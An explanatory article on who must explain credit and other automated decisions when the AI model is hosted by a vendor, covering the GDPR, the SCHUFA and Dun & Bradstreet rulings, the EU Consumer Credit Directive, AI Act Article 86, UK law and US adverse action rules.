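# Explaining AI decisions when the model belongs to a vendor: legal duties, documentation and audits

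## Who owes an explanation when the model belongs to a vendor?

Banks, employers, insurers and public bodies use machine-learning models to help decide whom to lend to, whom to interview and which claims to pay. Laws in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere place an explanation duty on some of these organisations, which means they must tell the person affected how or why they reached a decision.

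Many organisations that use AI to make decisions did not build the model. They pay a vendor for access to a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers. Customers can only send data in and get a result back. The EU's AI Act usually calls the vendor the "provider", as does much of the research. The organisation that acts on the result, called the deployer, may then have to explain a calculation it has never seen.

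The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms about their AI and published answers from 196 firms in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material to their business. The share for highly material systems was 35% two years earlier, though the regulators warned that the two surveys differ in scope and respondents. The figures cover all uses of AI, the largest being operations and IT, so they don't show how many lending decisions rely on a vendor's model.

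### A refused loan

Suppose someone applies for a loan. The lender sends the applicant's income, debt ratio and number of missed payments to a vendor's hosted model. The model returns a score below the lender's cut-off, so the lender refuses the loan.

Real credit scores draw on more than three facts, but courts have seen similar cases. In a German case described by Verfassungsblog (2023), a lender turned down a woman because of her score from SCHUFA, a private credit-scoring company. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, the company told her that her score was 85.96. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. That dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated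 credit assessment*, 2025).

Four parties have a stake in the refused loan, and each knows different things about it. The applicant knows their finances, the refusal and any reasons the lender gives. They may not know which values the lender sent, so a wrong count of missed payments can go unnoticed. The lender knows those values, the score, its own cut-off and any further rules or human judgement it applied.

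The vendor holds the model, the data used to build it, and the record of later changes. It may not know where the lender set the cut-off or what happened to the applicant. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) reports that vendors in hiring may also lack reliable demographic data or any legal right to develop models with applicants' data, which makes it hard for them to check for discrimination. A regulator or outside auditor starts with none of this information and depends on what the other parties hand over or what the law lets it demand.

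A vendor can build its product on another firm's general-purpose model and run it on a third firm's servers, while the lender has a contract only with the vendor. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues used the term "accountability horizon" to describe how little a company sees of the supply chain beyond the partners it has contracts with. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) takes up this term.

### An explanation, a description and an audit

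Requests for "transparency" about the refused loan can mean different things, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

An individual explanation accounts for one decision about one person, so that the person can contest it or act on it. If a lender tells an applicant that missed payments lowered their score the most, the applicant can check whether those payments were missed, dispute the record, or decide to apply again in a year.

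A system description covers the model in general: its intended use, the data used to build it, how well it performs and where it fails. It is most useful to the deployer. For example, a lender that learns the vendor built the model on data from salaried borrowers has reason to be careful when using it for self-employed applicants. The shortest common form is the model card, a structured document written by the model's maker.

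An audit checks a system against stated criteria, but definitions differ on who may conduct one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts any structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) also requires that someone other than the system's maker conduct it. A vendor's tests of its own model can be an audit under the first definition but not the second, so a lender that receives an "audit report" should check who wrote it.

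Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes part of the same distinction in its guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*. It separates process-based explanations of how an organisation governs its system, from design to deployment, from outcome-based explanations of what happened in a particular case. The ICO tells organisations to consider both.

Individual reasons, audits and system descriptions each leave something out. If a model marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, every refused applicant could receive a true and specific reason without being able to detect the pattern, because it appears only when someone compares many decisions. An audit could find that pattern, but it would not help an applicant whom the model treated as designed, on the basis of somebody else's missed payments. A system description that lists all the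 inputs does not show which ones mattered for a particular applicant.

Audits also go out of date. Facchini had language models from several vendors decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, the vendors had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the route that Facchini used for testing. The fourth still ran under its old name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Even a careful audit report could therefore describe a model that a lender's vendor has since retired or changed.

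### What it takes to read a model

A trained model is a rule for turning inputs into an output, with details that a computer has worked out from examples. For a credit model, the examples are past borrowers whose repayment record is known. Training typically starts with arbitrary settings, called weights. The computer then scores each borrower, compares the scores with what happened, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps many times. Researchers often use "the model" to mean the finished rule, which *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the "learned prediction function".

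A scorecard's rule is short enough to read. It assigns points to named facts and adds them up. SCHUFA states that its new score runs from 100 to 999 points and consists of twelve criteria, each with its own points. According to PwC Legal, a consumer with no payment disruptions gets 264 points for that alone. Someone with the table and their own data can recompute the total and see where they lost points, so nobody has to produce a separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls such models interpretable and notes that the explanations they supply are faithful to what they compute.

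A large neural network can't be broken down in this way. It combines the inputs, then combines the results again in each successive layer, using up to billions of weights. No single weight stands for "missed payments", and the effect of one missed payment can depend on everything else in the application. One could print out every weight and intermediate value behind a particular score. Sheh and Monteath (2026) observe in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that this printout would in a sense be a complete account of the decision, but that it would be useless to a human reader for all but the most trivial problems.

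Deployers of such models therefore turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the decision. Unlike a scorecard's own points, these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Sheh and Monteath argue that infinitely many explanations fit any decision but only one matches the process that produced it, and that the recipient may be unable to tell which kind they have received.

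How much anyone can find out also depends on their access. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs to a model and see the outputs. A lender with this access could resubmit the application with no missed payments and see how the score changes. The vendor's engineers have white-box access, which lets them inspect the weights and internal computation. Casper and colleagues place various "grey-box" arrangements in between, where an outsider sees some internal values. They use a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for background material such as documentation, training data and internal test results, of which a model card is a small part.

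Papers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues class source code as outside-the-box material, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the code and the training procedure in white-box access, though typically not the training data. A contract that grants an auditor "white-box access" should list what that includes.

### Too complex to read, or secret

Access to a model and its readability are separate matters, but people confuse them because a model that lacks either is called a "black box". Rudin uses the term both for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that is proprietary. The lender in the example can't tell the two apart, because the score arrives without reasons whether the vendor's model is an impenetrable network or a twelve-line scorecard that the vendor keeps secret.

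COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is probably opaque because its maker keeps the formula secret. Its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand, according to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which discusses Rudin's distinction between secret models and complex ones. Rudin reports that a model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does. Conversely, some companies publish the weights of large language models for anyone to download, but this does not make the models easier to understand.

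When a company claims secrecy, the remedy is disclosure, though not necessarily to the public. Dun & Bradstreet pleaded trade secrets in the Austrian case, but the CJEU refused to treat them as an absolute ground for withholding information. The SAFE Finance Blog reports that the CJEU instead endorsed a procedure in which the company gives the material to a court, which decides what the customer may see.

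Disclosure does little to explain a complex model, because a court cannot tell from a billion weights why the model made a decision. A simpler model would help or, failing that, a post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues for the simpler model because complicated ones often do no better on structured data with meaningful features. Credit records are data of that kind, so her argument applies to the loan example with some force. It applies less readily to a language model that reads bank statements or letters from an employer. Vendors have a commercial motive to resist simpler models as well as disclosure because, as Rudin notes, a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could work out the answer themselves.

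SCHUFA's reform needed both simplification and disclosure. The company cut about 250 data points to twelve criteria, according to PwC Legal, and opened the formula to consumers. SCHUFA says that simplifying the scores made it possible for people to calculate their own. Disclosure alone would not have been enough, because most people could not have followed a formula with 250 data points, and a simpler formula would not have helped them if it had stayed secret.

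SCHUFA calls the new score "completely transparent", which is too strong. Only around 25 percent of the companies that had bought its older industry scores were using the new one, according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, so a refusal could still rest on an old score. A person can also follow how the points add up and still not know why SCHUFA chose those criteria and weights. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) quotes someone in Bavaria whose rating had dropped to "good" with no change in their finances that they could identify, and who found this neither transparent nor justified.

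### Where the duty and the evidence part ways

The explanation duty usually falls on the deployer, which took the decision and deals with the person. Buying the model in does not shift it. Under the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, an organisation that buys an AI system from a third party has the primary responsibility for ensuring that the system can produce explanations. (The duty can reach the company that computes the score as well, as Dun & Bradstreet found.)

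Facchini traces the problem to a rarely stated assumption that whoever must account for a system also controls it. With a hosted model, the lender answers for the decision, but the vendor decides when the model changes. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot describe how this leaves gaps in the records. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log inputs and outputs but not the model version, configuration or thresholds that shaped a specific result. Without version records, it can be impossible to tell which configuration produced a disputed decision.

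The British survey suggests that deployers know they are in this position. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that some 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the third-party AI they use, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. To make up for what they didn't know, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts.

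Commercial confidentiality probably explains much of the gap, but more openness would not close all of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a supplier may not know about a risk it has created, and that some risks arise only when one company's component is combined with another's. A vendor's model might work well on the borrowers it was built for but badly at the cut-off this lender chose, in which case neither company's files would show the problem. The paper argues for dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew and could have prevented.

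The lender in the example can usually produce the three values it sent, the score it received and the cut-off it applied. It can truthfully tell the applicant that the score was too low. But the applicant wants to know why it was low, and the vendor holds the weights, training data and change history that would help explain that.

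## What must be explained to people in Europe?

In the EU, a refused loan applicant may have a right to an explanation under three overlapping laws with different conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, has an explanation duty that applies to decisions software makes without a person. The duty in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), usually called the Consumer Credit Directive, applies to any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives a separate right to an explanation to people affected by certain high-risk systems.

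An applicant's rights to an explanation depend on whether software decides alone. If the lender's software refuses everyone below the cut-off, the GDPR and the credit directive both apply. If a loan officer weighs the score against other facts before refusing, the applicant may lose the GDPR right against the lender but keeps the right under the directive.

| | GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
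|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A deployer's decision based on a high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who owes it | The controller, which can be the company that computed the score | The creditor | The deployer |
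| Content | The logic of the processing, its significance and its expected consequences | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Main limits | A court or authority may restrict access to protect trade secrets or other people's data | Some credit is outside the directive, including mortgages | Critical infrastructure is excluded, and the right applies only where other EU law does not provide it |
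| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, though existing systems may be exempt |

### The GDPR and decisions without a human

The GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit agencies often do. Both require the controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for the person. Article 15 lets the person ask for the same information later.

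A lender that informs applicants when it collects their data has not yet decided on their applications, so it can only describe the system. To find out what happened in their own case, applicants generally have to make a request under Article 15.

Article 22 bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The duty to explain the decision still applies under these exceptions. A controller that relies on contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

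Scholars long disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to have a particular decision explained. Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but Article 22 leaves it out of its list of safeguards, and a recital cannot create a right by itself. Sceptics concluded that controllers only had to describe how their systems worked in general. Others replied that the information controllers must give is hardly "meaningful", as the GDPR requires, if it doesn't help a person contest the decision. In 2025, the CJEU settled the main point in the Dun & Bradstreet case, in favour of a right to an explanation of the individual decision.

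Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful and "not a token review", according to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities cited in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). A loan officer who always follows the score would not meet that standard.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. The French regulator CNIL, which received the original complaint and worked on the case, describes the findings in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated accounts with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention, and drivers with blocked accounts could not earn money through the platform. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated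 driver suspensions* adds that the company had not properly told drivers about the deactivations and that it will appeal. The case is more useful for showing when the GDPR's rules apply than what a good explanation contains.

### SCHUFA: a bought score can be the decision

When a lender buys a score from a vendor, it can be unclear who made the decision. The vendor can say it only supplied a number, while the lender can say it doesn't know how the vendor arrived at it. The CJEU addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case.

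The claimant, a German woman, was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

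She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if somebody else used the score to decide about a contract.

The CJEU examined whether there was a decision, whether it was based solely on automated processing, and whether it had legal or similarly significant effects, the three conditions for Article 22 to apply. As Verfassungsblog points out, nobody seriously disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers outcomes like a refusal of credit. The difficult question was whether a score counted as a "decision".

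The CJEU held that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", but recital 71 says that the term may include a "measure", so the judges read it as covering the result of a creditworthiness calculation. To assess the effect on the claimant, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

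The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could not demand the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. They could ask the lender, but the lender generally would not have the information. The CJEU chose its interpretation partly to avoid leaving the applicant with a right that nobody could satisfy.

The ruling exposed credit agencies to requests for information and also called into question whether they could lawfully produce scores. If a score is an automated decision, Article 22 prohibits producing it unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

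In the lender example, the judgment helps the applicant most if the lender applies the cut-off mechanically. The score then determines the outcome, so the company that computed it may owe the applicant an explanation directly. The judgment helps less if the lender treats the score as one of several factors. The vendor can then argue that the lender does not draw strongly on the score, and the lender can argue that its loan officer made the decision. If both arguments succeed, the GDPR's right to an explanation of an automated decision applies to neither company. Their success depends on how often low scores lead to refusals, which the applicant cannot easily find out.

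The SCHUFA judgment has another limit. It places the duty to explain on credit agencies, but not necessarily on every company that sells access to a hosted scoring model. The Wiesbaden court's question concerned a score that one controller passes to another. SCHUFA was a controller because it held its own data on consumers and scored them for its own business. A vendor that only runs a lender's data through a model, on the lender's instructions, may instead be a "processor", the GDPR's term for a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. The duty to explain then stays with the lender, even though the lender still cannot see inside the model.

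### Dun & Bradstreet: what the explanation must contain

The SCHUFA judgment established that a scoring company could owe an explanation but gave little guidance on what that explanation had to look like. The CJEU addressed that question in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a contract after an automated assessment. The contract would have cost €10 a month, and according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

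She had already won a final ruling from an Austrian court that Dun & Bradstreet Austria broke the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by failing to justify properly why it could not. Enforcement fell to the city authorities in Vienna, as Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* describes. Nobody could enforce the order without knowing what Dun & Bradstreet had to hand over, so an Austrian court referred the question to the CJEU.

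The CJEU ruled that the controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can tell which of their data the controller used, and how. The judgment also requires the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in a passage that datenschutz notizen quotes.

A general statement that the company uses statistical methods to estimate the risk of default does not meet those requirements, even if it is accurate, because it tells the applicant nothing about their own data. Providing the formula does not meet them either, because the CJEU held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, reads the judgment as ruling out a full description of every processing step for the same reason. He says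 the explanation should let the person check whether the data were accurate and whether the company used them lawfully.

The CJEU suggested meeting the standard with a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The judges said that this "could" be appropriate, so a controller may choose another form that also makes the decision intelligible. A lender with black-box access may be able to find a counterfactual by resubmitting altered applications.

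Suppose the lender in the example told the applicant, "We used your income, your debt ratio and your three missed payments. The missed payments lowered your score the most. With one or none, you would have passed our cut-off." The applicant would know which data the lender had used and how, and could object if they had in fact missed only one payment.

The word "actually" could turn out to be the most demanding part of the CJEU's judgment. A plausible explanation of a refusal is not enough if the model relied on something else, so the standard appears to require an explanation that is to some degree faithful to the model's calculation. A controller using a scorecard can meet it by reading off the points, but any account of a large neural network's decision that is short and clear enough for an applicant to follow will leave out most of the calculation. The CJEU did not say how much simplification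 it would accept.

### Who decides about trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law gave this argument some support, because it generally excluded access that would compromise a trade secret of the controller or a third party. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the conflict between access and secrecy must be decided case by case.

The court or data protection authority that receives the material from the controller weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. It could order full disclosure, partial disclosure or none. The same procedure applies if the material contains other people's personal data.

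This helps applicants because the company that wants to keep the secret no longer makes the final decision. But the process is slow for someone who needs a loan or a phone contract now. The SCHUFA claimant waited more than five years between her complaint and the CJEU's judgment, and her case then had to go back to the court in Wiesbaden. Courts can act faster once the standard is clear. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the Dun & Bradstreet ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

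The procedure also depends on the controller having the secret material. Dun & Bradstreet had its own method and could show it to a judge. A lender that sees only the vendor's scores does not have the model to submit, and the judgment does not cover how the lender could obtain it.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive has required consumer lenders in the EU to explain, on request, any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision. A vendor's score meets that condition however thoroughly a loan officer reviews the file. The wording isn't limited to refusals, so a borrower who got the loan could also ask how the lender assessed them.

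The directive lets the consumer demand three things from the creditor under the heading of "human intervention". The consumer can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also give the creditor their own view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. The consumer should therefore be able to reach someone at the creditor who can reconsider the case.

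Applicants have to ask for the explanation. When a lender rejects an application, Article 18(9) requires it to tell the applicant without delay. If it based the assessment on automated processing, it must also tell the applicant about that, the right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. It doesn't have to include the reasons for the rejection in that first message.

Other parts of Article 18 affect what the explanation can contain. The lender must use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, may not use social networks as an external source, and may not base the assessment on credit history alone. It must also document its assessment procedures and keep the information it used. A lender that follows these rules will at least have a record of the inputs, which an applicant needs to spot errors in them.

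Because this is a directive, each member state must write these rights into its own law, so details may differ between countries. The directive does not cover some kinds of credit, notably loans secured by a mortgage on a home.

The larger weakness, which also worried the CJEU in the SCHUFA case, is that Article 18(8) gives the consumer rights against the creditor but doesn't mention the company that computed the score. It also has no exception for a lender that can't explain the score because its vendor won't disclose how it works, so on the plain wording that lender still owes an explanation of the logic. It would have to get the information from the vendor, work out an explanation without the vendor's help or stop using the score.

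How full the explanation must be is debatable. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that a technical account of the model is not enough and that the lender should also justify the outcome by legal and other accepted standards. He worries that lenders will otherwise comply only formally, by giving consumers figures they can't use. His concern is reasonable, and the directive's reference to a "comprehensible" explanation partly supports it. There is less support in the text for a duty to justify the outcome legally, since the text requires an explanation of the logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing.

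### Has Article 86 of the AI Act started to apply?

Article 86 of the AI Act is broader than either of the other rights in that it covers any decision a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, whether or not a human was involved, and is not confined to credit. It applies to systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes creditworthiness assessment, recruitment, education and access to essential services.

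The right applies only if the decision affects the person significantly, in a way that they themselves consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly what role the AI system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. This duty focuses less on the model's inner workings than the GDPR's requirement to provide information about the "logic involved" does. A deployer might be able to meet much of the duty from its own files, for example by saying that the score was decisive and that the loan officer had no discretion below the cut-off.

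It is now complicated to say whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act was due to become generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the EU first amended it through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. News reports of the amendment often mentioned only that the high-risk rules had moved to December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) warns against assuming that everything was postponed and recommends checking the date of each provision.

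**Article 86 has fairly clearly applied since 2 August 2026**, the Act's general application date. The amended Article 113 postpones Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes these sections as the rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the obligations of providers and other operators. Article 86 is in the remedies section of Chapter IX, as Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* shows. The Omnibus neither amends Article 86 nor gives it a date of its own, so the general date applies.

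The reasons for the delay support the same conclusion. In recital 40, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities. A vendor needs standards to prove that its product complies, but a deployer can tell someone how it reached a decision without them.

There are two objections, one of them serious. The weaker one is that Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is postponed. A deployer could argue that no system has that status before December 2027. But Article 86 itself refers to the systems listed in Annex III, so a court could identify them without waiting for Article 6.

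The serious objection to requiring Article 86 explanations for current systems comes from Article 111(2), which the Omnibus rewrote. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before Chapter III applies on 2 December 2027, "this Regulation" applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this means that deployers of systems in use today owe no Article 86 explanation unless the design changes in that way. The provision makes an express exception for the Act's prohibited practices but none for the right to an explanation. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

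The exemption can also be read more narrowly. Recital 39 describes it in terms of products, as letting further units of an existing model stay on the market without new requirements or certification. SRD Rechtsanwälte likewise describes it as relief from the high-risk obligations. A court that followed this purpose could exempt old systems from the product rules and still let people ask how a deployer had decided about them. But the text better supports the literal reading, so a deployer is likely to rely on that reading if someone invokes Article 86 today.

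The exemption would be hard to manage for hosted models. It ends when a model's design changes significantly after the December 2027 date, and the vendor controls the design. A lender could have to start explaining decisions because of an update it did not request and may not have noticed.

Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or support a decision about them, but that duty is in the part of the Act postponed until December 2027. Until then, a person might have the right to an explanation under Article 86 without ever learning that an AI system was involved.

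### Does Article 86 cover credit scoring at all?

An applicant refused credit may be unable to rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. Article 86(3) limits that right to cases where EU law does not otherwise provide it. Górski argues that this excludes credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers a right to an explanation.

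For an ordinary consumer loan, he is probably right. The directive's right is at least as detailed, and it comes with a review of the decision. But Article 86(3) displaces the right only "to the extent" that another law provides it, so Article 86 can still apply to credit decisions outside the directive. The directive protects consumers, so it doesn't help a sole trader seeking a business loan, and it doesn't cover mortgages. Even for a consumer loan, the two rights may not match exactly. If the lender refused partly because of the score and partly because of a policy against lending for a certain purpose, the policy is a main element of the decision but arguably not part of the creditworthiness assessment.

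Since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, people affected by a solely automated decision already have a right to an explanation under the GDPR, so Article 86 of the AI Act adds little for them. Article 86 matters most when a human makes the decision with the help of a high-risk system and no sector-specific law requires an explanation. A typical case is a recruiter who rejects a candidate after looking at a vendor's ranking.

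### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU but has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. According to Rijo, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. The safeguards include telling the person about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act are not part of UK law. British courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments but do not have to follow them, so an applicant in London cannot count on the rule that a bought score is itself a decision, or on the CJEU's standard for explaining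 a decision.

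## What must be explained in the United States and elsewhere?

The United States has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. But since the 1970s, lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. The duty applies whether a loan officer, a computer or both made the decision, so there is no need to argue, as there is under the GDPR, about whether it was "solely" automated.

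Newer laws in Colorado, California, Australia and South Korea cover more than credit decisions. Some entitle people to an explanation of their own case, while Australia's law only requires organisations to publish the kinds of decisions they automate.

### The adverse action notice

In 1976, Congress amended ECOA to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Until then, a lender could just tell applicants that they did not meet its standards. Lawmakers thought it would help consumers to learn, for example, that they had been refused because of a recent job change or too much existing debt, according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

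A lender must send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens the terms or declines to raise a credit limit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, publishes the current rule, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. It gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender can give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that they may ask for them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has another 30 to reply, so someone who asks on the last day could wait four months after applying to learn the reasons.

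The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is insufficient to say that the refusal followed the lender's internal standards or policies, or that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The Federal Reserve's parallel version of the rule has the same wording in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

The lender in the example can most easily make the second of those statements, but Regulation B requires it to give the reasons for the low score, which depend on the vendor's model.

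Businesses have a right to reasons too. A firm with revenue of up to $1 million in its last financial year gets largely the same treatment as a consumer, and a larger one can get written reasons if it asks in writing within 60 days. A sole trader refused a business loan is therefore better protected in the United States than under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which covers only consumers.

### How a lender selects the principal reasons

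Under the CFPB's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can list only factors in that system, and it can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even one that may look odd to the applicant, such as "age of automobile". There is no fixed number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help.

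The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The American duty is less demanding here than the one the CJEU set out in the Dun & Bradstreet case, which requires the company to explain how it used the person's data. The lender in the example could satisfy this part of the commentary by writing only "missed payments". An applicant who had missed one payment would then know to check that record but would not learn that the lender had counted three.

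For decisions based on a scoring system, the commentary describes two methods of selecting reasons. Both compare the points that the applicant got for each factor with an average:

- The first uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum needed to pass.
- The second uses the average for all applicants.

In either case, the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average become the reasons.

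Suppose the vendor's model were a scorecard, and the applicant got 20 points for payment record, 30 for debt ratio and 45 for income. Applicants who barely passed averaged 60, 40 and 50. The applicant fell short by 40 points on payment record, 10 on debt ratio and 5 on income, so the notice would list payment record first and debt ratio second. A comparison with all applicants can put the reasons in a different order, and the commentary allows either comparison.

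The first method is harder to use with a hosted model because it needs information from both companies. The vendor has the points for each factor, but the lender sets the minimum passing score, and a vendor that doesn't know that score can't tell which applicants barely passed. The second method avoids this problem. The commentary allows the averages to come from the system's development, so a vendor could calculate them from its own data before the lender had made any decisions. But this would compare the applicant with a population that might be quite different from the lender's customers.

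Both methods also require a separate score for each factor in an application, which a scorecard supplies but a neural network doesn't. The commentary accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the first two. It's hard to see how a lender could show this for a model that has no factor scores to compare with.

Many lenders combine a score with human judgement, which the commentary also covers. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If they pass and a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the officer looked at some of the facts used in the score. If the score falls into a grey band and the officer refuses the loan after a review, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender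 must name that fact.

These rules make it difficult for an American lender to avoid explaining a decision by involving a loan officer, as a lender sometimes can under the GDPR. The American lender must still give reasons and work out which part of its process produced them.

### When the score comes with its own reasons

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires a lender that relies on outside information, such as a credit report, to disclose that it did so. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the consumer.

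Under the CFPB commentary, a lender can't copy those key factors into the adverse action notice as a substitute for the ECOA statement of reasons. ECOA requires the lender's reasons for refusing, which may differ from the factors that lowered the score. For example, if an applicant had an acceptable credit score but was refused for having too much debt relative to their income, a list of what lowered the score would give the wrong reasons. Telling the applicant that the lender used a credit report isn't enough either. If the lender refused because the report showed overdue debts, it must give the overdue debts as the reason.

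If the lender based its decision on the score alone, the two lists may well overlap. The lender still has to establish that they do, and it remains responsible for the statement it sends.

Under the commentary, a lender that has a third party send its notices isn't liable for that company's mistakes if the lender supplied the right information on time and has reasonable procedures to prevent violations. This protection doesn't apply when the information itself is wrong, for instance because a vendor gave the lender the wrong reasons.

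### What the CFPB withdrew, and what still applies

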